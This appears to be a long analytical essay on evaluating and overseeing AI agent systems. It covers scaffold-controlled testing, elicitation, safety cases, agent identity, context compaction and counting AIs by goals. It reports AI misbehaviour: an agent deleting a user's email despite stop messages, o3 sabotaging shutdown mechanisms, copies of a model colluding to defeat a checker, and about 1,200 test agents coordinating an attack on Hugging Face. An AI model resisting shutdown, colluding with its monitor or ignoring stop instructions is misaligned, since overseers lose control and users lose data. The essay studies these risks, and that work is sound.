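*Position* (2026), a paper on setting hard limits to what AI models can do, sorts the available measures into three layers, two of which act on the model. Its conclusion is that each layer has characteristic failures when used alone, so developers should combine them. The examples in this table are illustrations:

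| Layer | A measure | One way it can fail alone |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leave out texts on making pathogens | A search tool supplies the same texts later |
| Weights | Train the model to refuse certain requests | Someone with a copy of the weights trains the refusals away |
| System | Screen inputs, outputs and actions | Someone runs the weights without the screen |

The purchasing assistant needs more than one layer of oversight. Only the scaffold can check a supplier's new bank account against the company's confirmed list. But if the model tends to invent approval numbers when a payment stalls, the developer should try to train that out, because other customers' scaffolds may not check for it.

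### Holding the scaffold constant

To find such a tendency, or to compare two models' skills, a tester has to know how much of a result comes from the model. Pengyu Zhu (not the Zhu who wrote with Cai), Sun and colleagues think most current tests of agents cannot show this. In *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (2026), they propose that testers hold everything around the model fixed whenever they compare models.

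Two sets of instructions in common use illustrate the problem. BFCL, a benchmark (a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule) for tool requests, gives the model about 200 words, mostly on the format of its output. The general-purpose scaffold smolagents gives it more than 2,000, including four worked examples and procedures for listing known facts, drawing up a plan and revising it along the way. If a model does better with the second set, some of the credit belongs to whoever wrote those instructions.

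Smaller choices in scaffold design can also affect results. When a model puts a stray comma in a tool request, a strict program records a failure, while a lenient one repairs the request and continues. When a long job fills the context window, one scaffold drops the oldest text and another stores it for retrieval. The same model may fail with the first scaffold because it has lost an early observation, but finish the job with the second.

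A model's score can also depend on what the web returns during the test. Zhu and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, on three web-search tasks, once with the live web and once with saved copies of the source pages, keeping the prompts, tools and step limit the same. The model failed all three tasks on the live web and succeeded at all three with the saved pages. One task was to name the richest Chinese billionaire in *Forbes* in April 2025. With the saved pages, the model correctly answered Zhang Yiming. The live search put an outdated Wikipedia snippet first, and the model answered Zhong Shanshan. In another task, a school's website blocked every request, and the model ran out of steps before confirming the headmaster's name, although the right name had appeared in its searches. Three hand-picked tasks can't show how often this happens, but they show that every step in a log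 can look sensible even when the run ends in a wrong answer that has little to do with the model.

The proposal separates the machinery of a test from its content:

| Part of the test | Same for every model | Free to vary between benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The procedure around the task: planning steps, worked examples, replanning | The task itself, such as a customer-service role |
| Tools and memory | The format of requests, the program that reads them, the way past steps reappear in the prompt | Which tools the benchmark offers |
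| Environment | A numbered version that resets to the same state | The subject area |
| Scoring | A small set of measures and one list of failure types | What counts as success on a given task |

Zhu and colleagues would also have testers report the length of the path, the amount of text processed and the time taken alongside correctness, and call one model strictly better only if it does better on all of these measures. The standard would have numbered releases. Each change would be discussed publicly, and scores from different releases would not be compared directly. They take the versioning from MLPerf, a benchmark for computer hardware. Companies that sell agents could still design their scaffolds however they liked, because the standard covers only comparisons between models.

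Assessing the model itself still means testing it with a scaffold. Zhu and colleagues argue that ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks are not enough, because skill at long tasks appears only over a series of decisions, in which the model uses tools that change things and has to recover from errors. They compare their framework to a wind tunnel, which fixes the air so that engineers can measure the wing. The scaffold is part of the test equipment, and the model is what is being measured.

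The abstract mentions "migration case studies", but the main example of such a move is other people's work. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, whose authors include Kapoor and Narayanan, moved several benchmarks from their own scaffolds to a shared one based on smolagents, then ran several models and found systematic differences from the original scaffolds. The move is therefore feasible and changes the scores, but it is harder to say whether the new scores are closer to the truth about the models. The paper's other comparisons, of prompts and memory formats, describe how the designs differ without measuring the effect on any model.

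The proposal also doesn't require scaffolds to share planning instructions. Zhu and colleagues recommend smolagents but would allow other scaffolds that call the model, handle tool requests and represent memory in the same way, and they expect the scores to remain directly comparable. Two scaffolds could meet all three conditions and still differ by 1,800 words of advice on how to plan, even though the standard was meant to remove such differences.

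### The price of testing every combination

Cost gives a further reason to start with the model. Imagine a software company that sells purchasing assistants and offers its customers 5 models, 6 sets of tools and 4 scaffolds. It wants to test each combination with 3 starting memories: an empty notes file, a month of notes and a year of notes. That makes

$$5 \times 6 \times 4 \times 3 = 360$$

configurations. With 100 tasks per configuration at $2 each, the bill is $72,000. A sixth model adds 72 configurations and $14,400. Testing just the five models on one standard scaffold, with one set of tools and an empty file, costs $1,000, and a sixth model adds $200.

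The assistants' notes can also grow once customers start using them, since every order can add a line. If a file could contain any combination of only 20 possible lines, it would have $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 possible states, each of which might affect the next purchase.

The raw count exaggerates the difficulty, though, because testers rarely need to run every combination. Thirty well-chosen configurations out of the 360 would cover every pair of choices at least once, such as each model with each tool set and each scaffold with each starting memory, and would cost $6,000 to test. These tests would miss problems that arise only when three particular choices are combined, but a company could afford them. Testing just the five models is cheaper, but it saves money only if the results reveal something about the configurations that nobody ran, and a cost comparison can't show whether they do.

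### A standard scaffold is still a scaffold

Someone who prefers to assess whole systems has an obvious objection. The score from a standard scaffold belongs to the model in that scaffold, which is one configuration among the 360, and perhaps one that no customer uses. These invented success rates show what can go wrong:

| | Standard scaffold | Scaffold built for A | Scaffold built for B |
|---|---|---|---|
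| Model A | 55% | 75% | 50% |
| Model B | 60% | 52% | 65% |

B leads by five points on the standard scaffold, but A leads by ten when each model has the scaffold built for it. A tester who reported that A succeeds 55% of the time would also miss what A can do in the product customers buy.

Differences like these are plausible because developers train models on particular formats, as Anthropic does with certain common tools. Zhu and colleagues argue against using Claude Code or Codex as the test scaffold for a similar reason, since the test would measure how well a competitor's model works with software designed for another model. But a neutral scaffold may also suit some models better than others, which makes the wind tunnel a poor comparison, because wings aren't trained for particular test conditions.

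They concede that a controlled test is less realistic than deployment. They compare it to a written examination and add that a candidate who fails is unlikely to succeed in practice. That may be good enough for a customer who wants a competent assistant, but it is much less reassuring to a tester looking for dangerous skills, who needs to know whether a model that failed in the laboratory would also fail if a criminal gave it a better scaffold.

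Defenders of model testing can reply that nobody has to stop at the standard scaffold. Testers can build the strongest scaffold they can, with the best prompts and tools they can find, and record how well the model does with it. The usual name for this is elicitation. If $s(M, H)$ is the score of model $M$ in scaffold $H$, and $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of scaffolds the testers tried, then

$$\max_{H \in \mathcal{T}} s(M, H) \;\le\; \sup_{H} s(M, H)$$

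The left side is what the testers found, and the right side is the most that any scaffold could get out of the model. For model A in the table, the left side is 75%, but the true limit might be 76% or 95%. Elicitation therefore gives a minimum for what a model can do, and that minimum rises as testers get better at building scaffolds. Elicitation also has a different purpose from the standard scaffold, which is meant to compare models under equal conditions.

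Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the model is the right unit for judging safety, but in *AI safety is not a model property* they recommend something close to assessing the model itself. They want testers to stop asking whether someone can misuse a model, since the answer is always yes, and to find out what attackers can newly do with the latest models. That may require building better attack systems, such as one that gathers personal details from social media, writes a phishing email, takes over an account and hides the evidence.

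Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers will try hard enough to find dangerous uses of their own models. A developer that finds its model gives out dangerous information can retrain it. But if it builds a powerful hacking system around the model and the system works, the developer may have no fix and will have to admit that it is releasing the model anyway. This gives developers a reason not to find out. Narayanan and Kapoor would have outsiders do the testing, though they warn that the testers' funding can also raise questions.

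Elicitation also reduces the savings. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an early commentary on OpenAI's testing policy, welcomed a promise to push models to their limits at every doubling of computing power but warned that this would be neither fast nor cheap. In the example above, testing each model with every combination of the four scaffolds and six tool sets would take 120 configurations, even with an empty notes file.

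The method measures skills better than dispositions. A stronger scaffold usually helps a model do what it is trying to do, so the best result is evidence of its skill. But the scaffold that makes the purchasing assistant most competent may not be the one in which it is most likely to pay a forged invoice or invent an approval number. To find such habits, a tester has to look for the conditions that bring them out, which may be ordinary.

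### Certified parts and systems in use

McDermid and colleagues, safety researchers at the University of York, use "upstream" for assessments of a general-purpose AI model apart from any particular application, and "downstream" for assessments of a product in its context of use. In 2024, the large developers' frameworks were mostly upstream. Google DeepMind, for example, set thresholds for what a model could do in areas such as cyberattacks and biological threats. Traditional safety engineering is downstream. It starts from a hazard, such as a syringe pump that delivers the wrong dose, and works back to the faults that could cause it.

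Engineers sometimes assess a part before they know where it will go. The car industry's standard ISO 26262 allows for this, calling such a part a "safety element out of context", and McDermid and colleagues see a resemblance to testing an AI model on its own. But one of them advised on a flat electric motor that a manufacturer might fit to all four wheels of a car, to the rear wheels only, or to each front wheel with a single motor on the rear axle. Analysing the motor for all possible layouts was more complex than analysing one actual design, and a language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

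McDermid and colleagues also doubt that anyone can judge a risk without its context. In a care home, a humanoid robot works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so it needs limits on the force it applies. In a factory, the people at risk are more likely to be maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. Test results are also hard to interpret without knowing the setting. Traditional engineers may aim for fewer than one unsafe failure in a million operations, while attempts to bypass AI models' safeguards with prompts have succeeded tens of percent of the time. They point out that whether this is acceptable depends on the use.

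An "inability" argument, which holds that the model could not cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting, would avoid the need for context. Because it covers every scaffold that someone might realistically build, it is only as good as the elicitation behind it. McDermid and colleagues question how strong it can be when nobody fully understands the model. The argument also gets harder to make as models improve. Developers have begun to rest their case on safeguards, as the title of *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* indicates, and some of those safeguards are outside the weights.

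McDermid and colleagues would keep both kinds of assessment and nest one inside the other. They use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The first argument would cover a general-purpose model's dangerous capabilities and guardrails, mainly with evidence from tests. It would support a second argument about the model as adapted to a specific purpose, which would support a third about the whole system and its hazards. A hospital and a bank could then reuse the evidence about the general-purpose model, but each would have to make its own case for the rest. They put retrieval in the second argument, so the "model" that an assessor approves for the hospital would already include the documents it searches.

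## The case for treating it as a set of parts

The six calls in the toner order may run on six different copies of the model, and another assistant may be using the same notes file. Some researchers conclude that a system like this is too loosely connected to count as one agent. Others accept that developers can build unified agents from language models, but think it is safer to keep the parts separate. Under either view, an overseer would examine the components and the connections between them. But the first view is about what today's systems are and the second is about how to build them, so one could be right and the other wrong.

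### Four conditions for being an agent

Elija Perrier and Michael Timothy Bennett make the first claim in *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (2025). They list four conditions a system must meet before it makes sense to say that it plans or pursues goals, though meeting all four is not enough to make it an agent.

| Condition | What it requires | A doubt about the purchasing assistant |
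|---|---|---|
| Identifiability | An observer can tell the agent apart from its surroundings and from other agents | Two assistants share the notes file |
| Continuity | It stays recognisably the same during one run, while still adapting | The sixth call knows about the first only from text |
| Persistence | It stays the same from one run to the next, and small disturbances do not transform it | Monday's prompt may leave out a rule that Friday's included |
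| Consistency | Its descriptions, aims and actions do not contradict each other | It may recommend supplier B and then order from supplier A |

Perrier and Bennett argue that four features of language models make these conditions hard to meet. The model is stateless, so any continuity has to come from the scaffold. Its output is partly random, so the same request could produce an order from supplier B in the morning and from supplier A in the afternoon. It is also sensitive to wording, so "we're out of toner" might lead to a different purchase from "please reorder toner". Finally, the assistant's instructions, the stock list and a supplier's email all reach the model as text, which makes it hard to say where the assistant ends and its surroundings begin.

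A memory store does not reliably solve this problem because, as Perrier and Bennett write, "Memory is just another form of context." The line about supplier A's leaking toner reaches the model only as part of the prompt, where all the other text also influences the output, and the model may still produce an order that contradicts it. The store also makes the assistant harder to identify. Perrier and Bennett think it is unclear whether two assistants that share a model and part of their memory stores are two agents or two views of the same system.

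Perrier and Bennett are right about the model, but continuity could belong to the whole loop. If the scaffold includes the line about the leak in the prompt for every order, and the model nearly always follows it, then the assistant remembers the leak for most practical purposes. Testers can measure how often this happens, and Perrier and Bennett want them to. They don't oppose using these systems, but they suspect that making one more stable also makes it less versatile. If so, better scaffolding could reduce the problem but never remove it.

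### Measuring whether it stays the same

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, turn the four conditions into measurements and add a fifth, recovery.

| Measure | What the tester does | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiability | Starts the agent repeatedly and asks for its name and role | Answers close to the intended description |
| Continuity | Mentions a fact early in a session and asks for it later | Facts recalled correctly |
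| Consistency | Asks the same question in several wordings | Pairs of answers that agree |
| Persistence | Restarts the agent and asks again who it is and what it is trying to do | Similarity between successive accounts |
| Recovery | Misleads the agent about its purpose, then corrects it | How much of the change the correction reverses |

They ran five experiments, each built around one of these measures. GPT-4o-mini wrote the agents' profiles, played the agents and judged their answers. These are the scores from the first set of tests:

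| Experiment built around | Identifiability | Continuity | Consistency | Persistence | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiability | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Continuity | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Consistency | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Persistence | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Recovery | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The agents never reliably gave their assigned name and role, and they failed the consistency test in the experiment designed to probe it. But the numbers deserve some suspicion. Perrier and Bennett describe 30 to 50 trials per condition as typical, and averages over that many trials seldom come out at exactly 0 or 1. The formula for persistence may be part of the reason. It divides the distance between successive accounts by the largest distance between any two accounts, plus a tiny constant $\epsilon$ that prevents division by zero. With only two sessions there is just one distance, $d$,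 and the score becomes

$$\mathcal{P} = 1 - \frac{d}{d + \epsilon} = \frac{\epsilon}{d + \epsilon}$$

If $\epsilon$ is 0.001 and the accounts differ by only 0.1, the score is about 0.01. An agent that described itself in slightly different words would therefore score almost the same as one that had forgotten everything.

In a second set of tests, the agents also had to fill in a plan of a few stages, choosing a tool for each, while another model inserted irrelevant text into their prompts. Agents that could not state their names often planned well when they had tools. Agents with a retrieval memory chose and described their tools less well than agents with no long-term memory, although both groups had perfect persistence scores. Perrier and Bennett call this counter-intuitive and say it needs more work. It is awkward for their wider argument because it suggests that an overseer can learn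 little from a stable self-description about how well the system will do its job. The scores come from GPT-4o-mini, so they don't show how current models would perform.

### A rule that stays in storage

Perrier and Bennett's later paper, *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026), depends less on what an agent says about itself. It distinguishes between an instruction the system has stored and one that is active, meaning that it can affect the model's next output. In the paper's example, an assistant's role includes protecting privacy. If its privacy rule is only in the memory store, and retrieval has not put it in the context window for the current call, the rule does not constrain what the model does.

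Suppose the purchasing assistant's notes include the line "Never give a supplier an employee's home address." An employee called Dana is working from home, and the manager asks the assistant to send her a chair from supplier B.

1. The retrieval system searches the notes for passages that resemble the request. It finds chair prices, supplier B's delivery times and Dana's contact details. The privacy rule mentions neither chairs nor Dana, so it ranks too low to be included.
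2. The model writes an order with Dana's home address in it, and the scaffold sends the email.
3. The next morning, the manager asks what the assistant's policy on home addresses is. This question closely resembles the rule, so retrieval finds it, and the model states the policy correctly.

An auditor who asked the assistant about its rules would pass it, and so would one who inspected the notes file, since the file had contained the rule all along.

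Perrier and Bennett express the problem in a line of logic. Let $p$ mean that the delivery task is active, let $q$ mean that the privacy rule is active, and let $\Diamond$ mean "at some step within a chosen stretch of time". Then

$$\Diamond(p \wedge q) \Rightarrow \Diamond p \wedge \Diamond q$$

but the reverse does not hold. If the task and the rule were active together at some step, then each was active at some step. But each can be active at some step without the two ever being active together, which is what happened with Dana's chair.

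They propose two scores based on logs of what was active at each step. The weak score is the share of time windows in which every required instruction was active at least once. The strong score is the share in which all of them were active at the same step. If the assistant handled ten deliveries, and the task and the rule were both active at some point in nine of them but active together in only six, the weak score would be 0.9 and the strong score 0.6. Even the strong score may be too generous, because it counts a window if the instructions were active together at any step, which might come before the step that sends the email. Safety depends most on whether the rule was active when the model chose the action.

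Perrier and Bennett prove that more retrieval can lower the strong score, because long retrieved passages can push a short block of rules out of the context window. Also, if a company has forty rules and the prompt has room for only thirty, no single call can take account of all forty. These results apply to a simplified scaffold, and Perrier and Bennett leave measuring real ones to future work.

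Rules that work without the model reading them are also an exception to the claim that a stored rule constrains nothing until it reaches the context. The $500 limit is in the scaffold's code and stops larger payments whatever the prompt contains. Perrier and Bennett allow for this by counting settings in the software as active.

### When the scaffold shortens the conversation

A rule can also be in the context window at the start of a job and disappear before the end. When a conversation becomes too long, many scaffolds replace it with a summary, a step called compaction. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested how this affects rules. In each session, the model received a rule, did a series of ordinary tasks and then received a request that it could fulfil only by breaking the rule. With the full conversation in view, none of the seven models broke it. After compaction, they broke it in 30%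 of sessions. Violations of one rule, a $100 spending limit, rose from zero to 43%.

Most of the losses were in rules that a company might make up for itself. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules like the spending limit, but by only 6 for norms that models tend to follow anyway, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Training had put some version of those norms in the weights, so models could still follow them without the text. This is a second exception to the claim about stored rules.

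Chen then had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table gives the share of sessions in which the acting model broke a company rule, with 15 sessions for each pair:

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

This is good evidence for looking at the parts. GLM seemed immune to the problem in the main experiment, but it broke the rule in about half the sessions when it worked from DeepSeek's summaries, so its apparent good behaviour came largely from the way it wrote summaries. Chen goes further and concludes that violations depend on the summariser and not on the acting model, but the top row doesn't support that. DeepSeek wrote all the summaries in that row, and the violation rate still ranged from 33% to 93% depending on which model acted.

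Chen deliberately made the summaries very short, and gentler compaction did less damage. But *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found large losses with summarising prompts taken from existing tools. On average, the summarisers kept 17% of the instructions that limited how a task should be done. In one experiment, an agent had to suggest emails for deletion and wait for approval. It deleted emails without approval in none of 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 of 100 afterwards. When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the number fell to 13. So putting a rule back in the context window helps, but doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it.

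Ordinary performance tests can miss this. According to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), forcing compaction hardly changed models' scores on long tasks. In records of real coding sessions, however, compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build. A purchasing assistant could therefore keep ordering the right chairs after losing the rule about home addresses.

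### Forgetful people and determined software

Perrier and Bennett consider the objection that people also forget and contradict themselves, yet are still considered agents. They answer that a person persists however anyone describes them, whereas a language model agent exists only through text that can change. A company has no body either, but stable legal practices keep it the same company from year to year.

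The answer explains why a forgetful person is still one person, but it leaves open whether the purchasing assistant is one agent. If legal practices can make a company a single agent, then an account, a fixed set of permissions and a protected record might do the same for an assistant. Perrier and Bennett would say that the model's behaviour could still vary within that framework, but a company's behaviour can also vary when its staff change. The two cases seem to differ in degree, which is a better fit for their proposal to measure identity than for their claim that these systems are not normal agents.

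More seriously, a system can fail their conditions and still do organised harm. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent running on the OpenClaw software to suggest emails to delete, and told it not to act until she said so. Fortune (2026) reports that this had worked for weeks on a test inbox. In a post that Simon Willison reproduces, Yue explains that her real inbox, which was much larger, triggered compaction, and this lost her instruction. The agent began deleting her mail and carried on after she sent it several messages telling it to stop. A comment in its commands mentioned looping until everything old was gone. She had to run to the computer to stop it.

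That agent would do badly on continuity, since partway through the session it lost the most important thing its user had told it. But for those few minutes it pursued a clear objective through a series of steps. It did not need to remember how the session began, or be the same agent the next day, to cause the harm. Chalmers regards a thread of connected calls as a candidate for being a single subject, and one thread was enough to cause the harm here. An overseer who decided that the system was too unstable to be an agent, and so did not ask what it was trying to do, would have missed the danger.

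The incident still supports part of the case for examining components, because the fault arose at an identifiable step that can be repaired without changing the model. Wang and colleagues built a program that copies such instructions out of the conversation and adds them back after the summary, and it preserved over 90% of them. But checking each component separately might have found nothing wrong, since the model followed the instruction when it could read it, and a summary can describe a task well while leaving out a condition. Treating the system as a set of parts works only if the inspector also tests what passes between them.

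### Keeping the roles apart

The second version of the view holds that developers need not build assistants as agents, whether or not today's assistants are agents. An agent needs goals, some knowledge of its situation, the ability to plan and the means to act, and different components can supply these. People already divide them up. A management consultant can plan for a client without sharing the client's goals, and a board of directors plans for a company that has no mind of its own.

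The engineer Eric Drexler calls designs of this kind role architectures. He argues that researchers long expected a highly capable AI to be an agent with lasting goals, and that language models have shown otherwise, because they can do intelligent work without goals of their own. He accepts that a model can easily play a character with dangerous goals, and that a long-term memory could make such a character last. His solution is to give each model call a narrow role with specified inputs and a limited range of actions, and to leave the important choices to people. The purchasing assistant might look like this:

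| Role | Who or what fills it | What an inspector can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | The company's written buying policy | The policy itself |
| Knowing the situation | The stock count and contract search | Whether the reports match the stock room |
| Planning | A model call that proposes three possible orders | The proposals |
| Evaluating | Another model call that compares them with the policy | Its reasons, and its response to deliberately bad proposals |
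| Choosing | The office manager | Her decisions |
| Acting | Ordinary code that can use the card | The code and the payment records |

The model that plans is separate from the code that spends money, and neither can do the other's job. Each model call is a short task that begins from the same starting point, so testers can repeat it many times. The system can still work on long projects, because drawing up a five-year plan can itself be a short task. Drexler would also have people carry out large plans in stages and review them as they go, to limit the damage from any single mistake. His approach only requires the models to do roughly what people want most of the time.

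Dividing work into roles used to be expensive because each role needed a trained person. With language models, a new role may need only a different prompt, and an extra check takes some computing time. Drexler argues that a general model makes it easier to fill many specialised roles. He says the observation that simple, general methods in machine learning usually beat elaborate ones concerns how developers train models, so it is not an objection to dividing work into roles.

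Some of the components may be less separate than they appear in the table. If the same model both plans and evaluates, the two roles can share a blind spot. It may also be hard to train a component to plan well without giving it preferences of its own, which could influence its proposals. The office manager sees only three options, so a planner that always left out the cheapest supplier could affect what the company buys without making the choice. If developers train the components together, the messages between them may come to carry information that a human reader doesn't notice, even if they are written in ordinary English.

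### Why the parts may grow back together

The main practical objection is that parts developed to work together usually perform better than interchangeable parts. Planning often involves deciding what to find out next, so a planner that can't run its own searches has to work with whatever another component selects. Information also gets lost between components. If a fact has to pass through three components and each passes it on 95% of the time, it reaches the end with probability 0.95³, or about 86%.

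A company could respond to such losses with a series of reasonable changes. After the planner proposes toner that is already on order, the developer lets it read the stock records directly. The manager gets tired of approving boxes of paper, so the company lets the planner place orders under $50. Then someone gives the planner a notes file so that it stops suggesting supplier A. Although nobody decided to build a unified agent, the planner now has knowledge of its situation, the ability to plan, a memory and the means to act.

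The strength of this pressure is uncertain. Where mistakes are serious, a company may accept slower work so that it can inspect the parts, much as it already requires two signatures on large cheques. Drexler acknowledges that safe role architectures would not stop less careful developers from building unified agents. His worry is hard to reconcile with the first version of the view, since anyone who fears that the parts will join into an effective agent must believe that language models can form one.

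The purchasing company's original diagram of six roles would gradually become a poor guide to the system it was running. An inspector could still find all six roles, but would have to check the current permissions and how the planner uses them to discover that most of the work now happens in one place.

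## The case for drawing the boundary around shared goals

A list of roles or components can stay the same while the work moves between parts of a system. Some writers therefore count agents by their goals instead. On this view, processes that pursue one coherent set of goals make up one agent, whatever software they run in. The purchasing assistant's main loop and the subagent with the five o'clock deadline would count as two agents, although they belong to the same product. The toner model and the furniture model could be one agent if both work to cut the company's total spending.

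Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, make the most developed case for this view. They are two law professors and a philosopher, and they call what they are looking for "thick identity": a sorting of AI processes into lasting units, each with stable, coherent goals. (Thin identity, by contrast, only links an AI system's action to the person or company answerable for it.)

Arbel and colleagues begin with a story set in 2030. Someone accepts an AI assistant's offer to speed up the home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on another company's model and sends out some cheap open-source models to survey the neighbourhood. Three months later the FBI calls, because the household has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The cheap models no longer exist, and nobody recognises the program that approved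 the connection. They ask how many AI actors the story contains. The assistant and its copies might be one agent or eighteen, and the other companies' models might or might not belong with them.

### Two twins and one penalty

The answer matters to Arbel and colleagues because they want the law to influence AI agents directly, as well as the people who use them. Their argument has four steps:

1. An AI agent's goals come from several sources, including its training, the provider's instructions, the user's request and its surroundings. Nobody fully controls the result, so the agent will sometimes pursue ends that no person chose.
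2. People delegate work to avoid supervising every step, so penalties on people alone will leave some harm undeterred. The law punishes a violent shop worker as well as the shop for the same reason.
3. A system that pursues goals adjusts to costs. A penalty that sets back its goals can therefore change what it does.
4. The penalty has this effect only if it falls on the unit that has the goals.

None of this requires the agent to be conscious. It has to behave as though it were pursuing goals competently.

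To support the fourth step, Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either of them does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, no punishment of Anna will change Betty's behaviour. The law should treat the twins as two agents and punish the one who acted.

In a second version, each twin is happy as long as at least one of them gets what she wants. Anna will confess to Betty's offences so that Betty can carry on, or give Betty her own property before a court can seize it. Here the law should treat the twins as one agent and punish both.

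The difference shows up if a punished twin gets nothing she wants (0) and an unpunished twin gets everything she wants (1). Anna's result is $a$ and Betty's is $b$. If Betty cares only about herself, her payoff is $b$. If the twins need only one success between them, their payoff is $\max(a, b)$.

| Who receives the punishment | Betty's payoff if she cares only about herself | Either twin's payoff if one success is enough |
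|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 1 |
| Anna | 1 | 1 |
| Betty | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the purchasing company's toner and furniture assistants each save it $300 a month by ordinary bargaining. The toner assistant could save another $1,000 by deceiving a supplier, and the penalty for deception is a four-month suspension. If the assistant's goal is to maximise its own savings, deception would gain $1,000 but lose $1,200, so the penalty should deter it. But if both assistants aim to maximise the company's total savings, and the furniture assistant can do three-quarters of the suspended assistant's work, the suspension costs the company only $300 and deception is profitable. Suspending both assistants would cost $2,400 and restore the deterrent.

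The example assumes that the assistants weigh costs in this way, which is the third step of the argument. Arbel and colleagues point out that AI agents already change their approach when a tool is missing or a method is slow. They have also built an online simulation in which readers can vary the legal stakes and see how language models respond. The simulation gives some evidence that models react to penalties described in a prompt. It's less clear whether a system working for months would keep track of a penalty a court might impose later.

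### What counts as a shutdown

The same question arises when developers test whether a model resists shutdown. A capable agent may have a reason to avoid being switched off, because almost any goal is then harder to achieve. But Arbel and colleagues argue that this depends on whether the system being switched off is the one that has the goals. If every copy of a model shares one set of goals, closing a single conversation barely hinders them because the other copies can continue, whereas it ends the agent if each thread has its own goals.

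Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models, partly because models that avoid shutdown pose safety risks. Arbel and colleagues note that the promise can make a system more willing to accept shutdown only if what Anthropic preserves shares that system's goals. If the agent is a thread, or a group of subagents with a common memory, preserving the weights may not have this effect.

It also matters whether the goal refers to the agent that has it. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro has not succeeded when a friend climbs it. Philosophers call such goals indexical. A purchasing assistant whose goal is for the stock room to be full has no reason to resist an equally good replacement, but it does if its goal is to be the one that fills the room. The distinction also bears on the concern that a model might copy its own weights to a computer outside the developer's control. If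 the model's goal is indexical, the copy would be a separate agent, and its success would not count as the original's.

Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, as evidence that the distinction affects behaviour. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the prompt asked it to allow "the machine" to be shut down instead of "yourself", o3 resisted less, but the other models tested did not. When the prompt added that the computer held the only copy of the model, which would never run again after a shutdown, every model that had already resisted did so more often.

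Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that at least some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. The experiment doesn't quite establish that, because the added sentence says not only that no other copy exists but also that the shutdown is permanent, and it draws attention to survival. Any of these could have caused the change. A cleaner test would tell the model in every run that other copies exist, and vary whether those copies will finish the same task or do something else. If the goals belong to the model as a whole, resistance to shutdown should fall when another copy will finish the task. The result would also apply mainly to the models tested, including o3, which is now old.

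### Threads and trees

Chalmers, who wrote about Otto's notebook with Clark, has since proposed the conversation thread as the unit for language models. On his account, someone who talks to a chatbot is talking to a virtual entity that lasts as long as the thread, whichever computers run it. This entity has what he calls quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which means roughly that an observer can interpret its behavior as believing and wanting things, whether or not it really does.

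Chalmers's account is close to that of Arbel and colleagues, who also judge by behaviour, but the two can give different counts. If the company's assistant opens one thread to negotiate with supplier A and another with supplier B, Chalmers would count two entities. Arbel and colleagues would count one agent if both threads pursued the same coherent goals. They borrow a test from the philosophy of personal identity, which they trace to John Locke. Under this test, mental states belong to one thinker if they are disposed to interact with each other, and with no others, in the way mental states typically do.

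Shared memory makes that test difficult to apply. If the thread dealing with supplier A records a price in the notes file and the other thread uses it to bargain with supplier B, something like a belief in one thread has guided an action in the other, though their instructions remain separate. The two threads would pass the test for only some of their quasi-beliefs, so passing may be a matter of degree.

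Discussions of AI individuality sometimes use examples from botany. Pando, a quaking aspen in Utah, looks like a forest of about 47,000 trees, but the trunks are genetically identical and grow from one root system. Someone cutting down a trunk can count it as one tree, since the rest stay standing, while someone studying a root disease would treat all the trunks as one organism. A cutting planted in another state would share Pando's genes but not its roots, and whether it counts as part of Pando depends on the purpose of the question.

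The right boundary for an AI system may depend on the purpose of drawing it. The weights are the right unit for an engineer looking for a flaw introduced in training, and the thread is right for a customer who wants to know what the assistant remembers of a conversation. Arbel and colleagues want to make penalties work, and their argument for grouping by goals is strongest for that purpose. It gives an auditor looking for a false line in the system's notes no reason to draw the same boundary.

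Grouping by goals matters for a common safeguard in which one copy of a model checks another. The safeguard assumes that the two copies have different interests, which may not hold if they share goals. They might cooperate even without exchanging messages, because each can use its own likely behaviour to predict the other's. For example, if one copy makes purchases and another checks the invoices, the buyer may be able to count on the checker to approve a doubtful payment because the buyer would do the same in the checker's position. Making the checker better at detecting forgeries would not fix this, though it could help if the copies were missing forgeries by accident.

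### Twelve hundred agents in July 2026

Most of these examples are hypothetical, but a real incident occurred in July 2026. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and intended each to work alone. Many found a way to communicate, and a large group went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside account of what the agents did. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI reading the records.

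About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR also looked at 533 agents that had been on the shared message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and found that over 90% of them quickly took part. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. The rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

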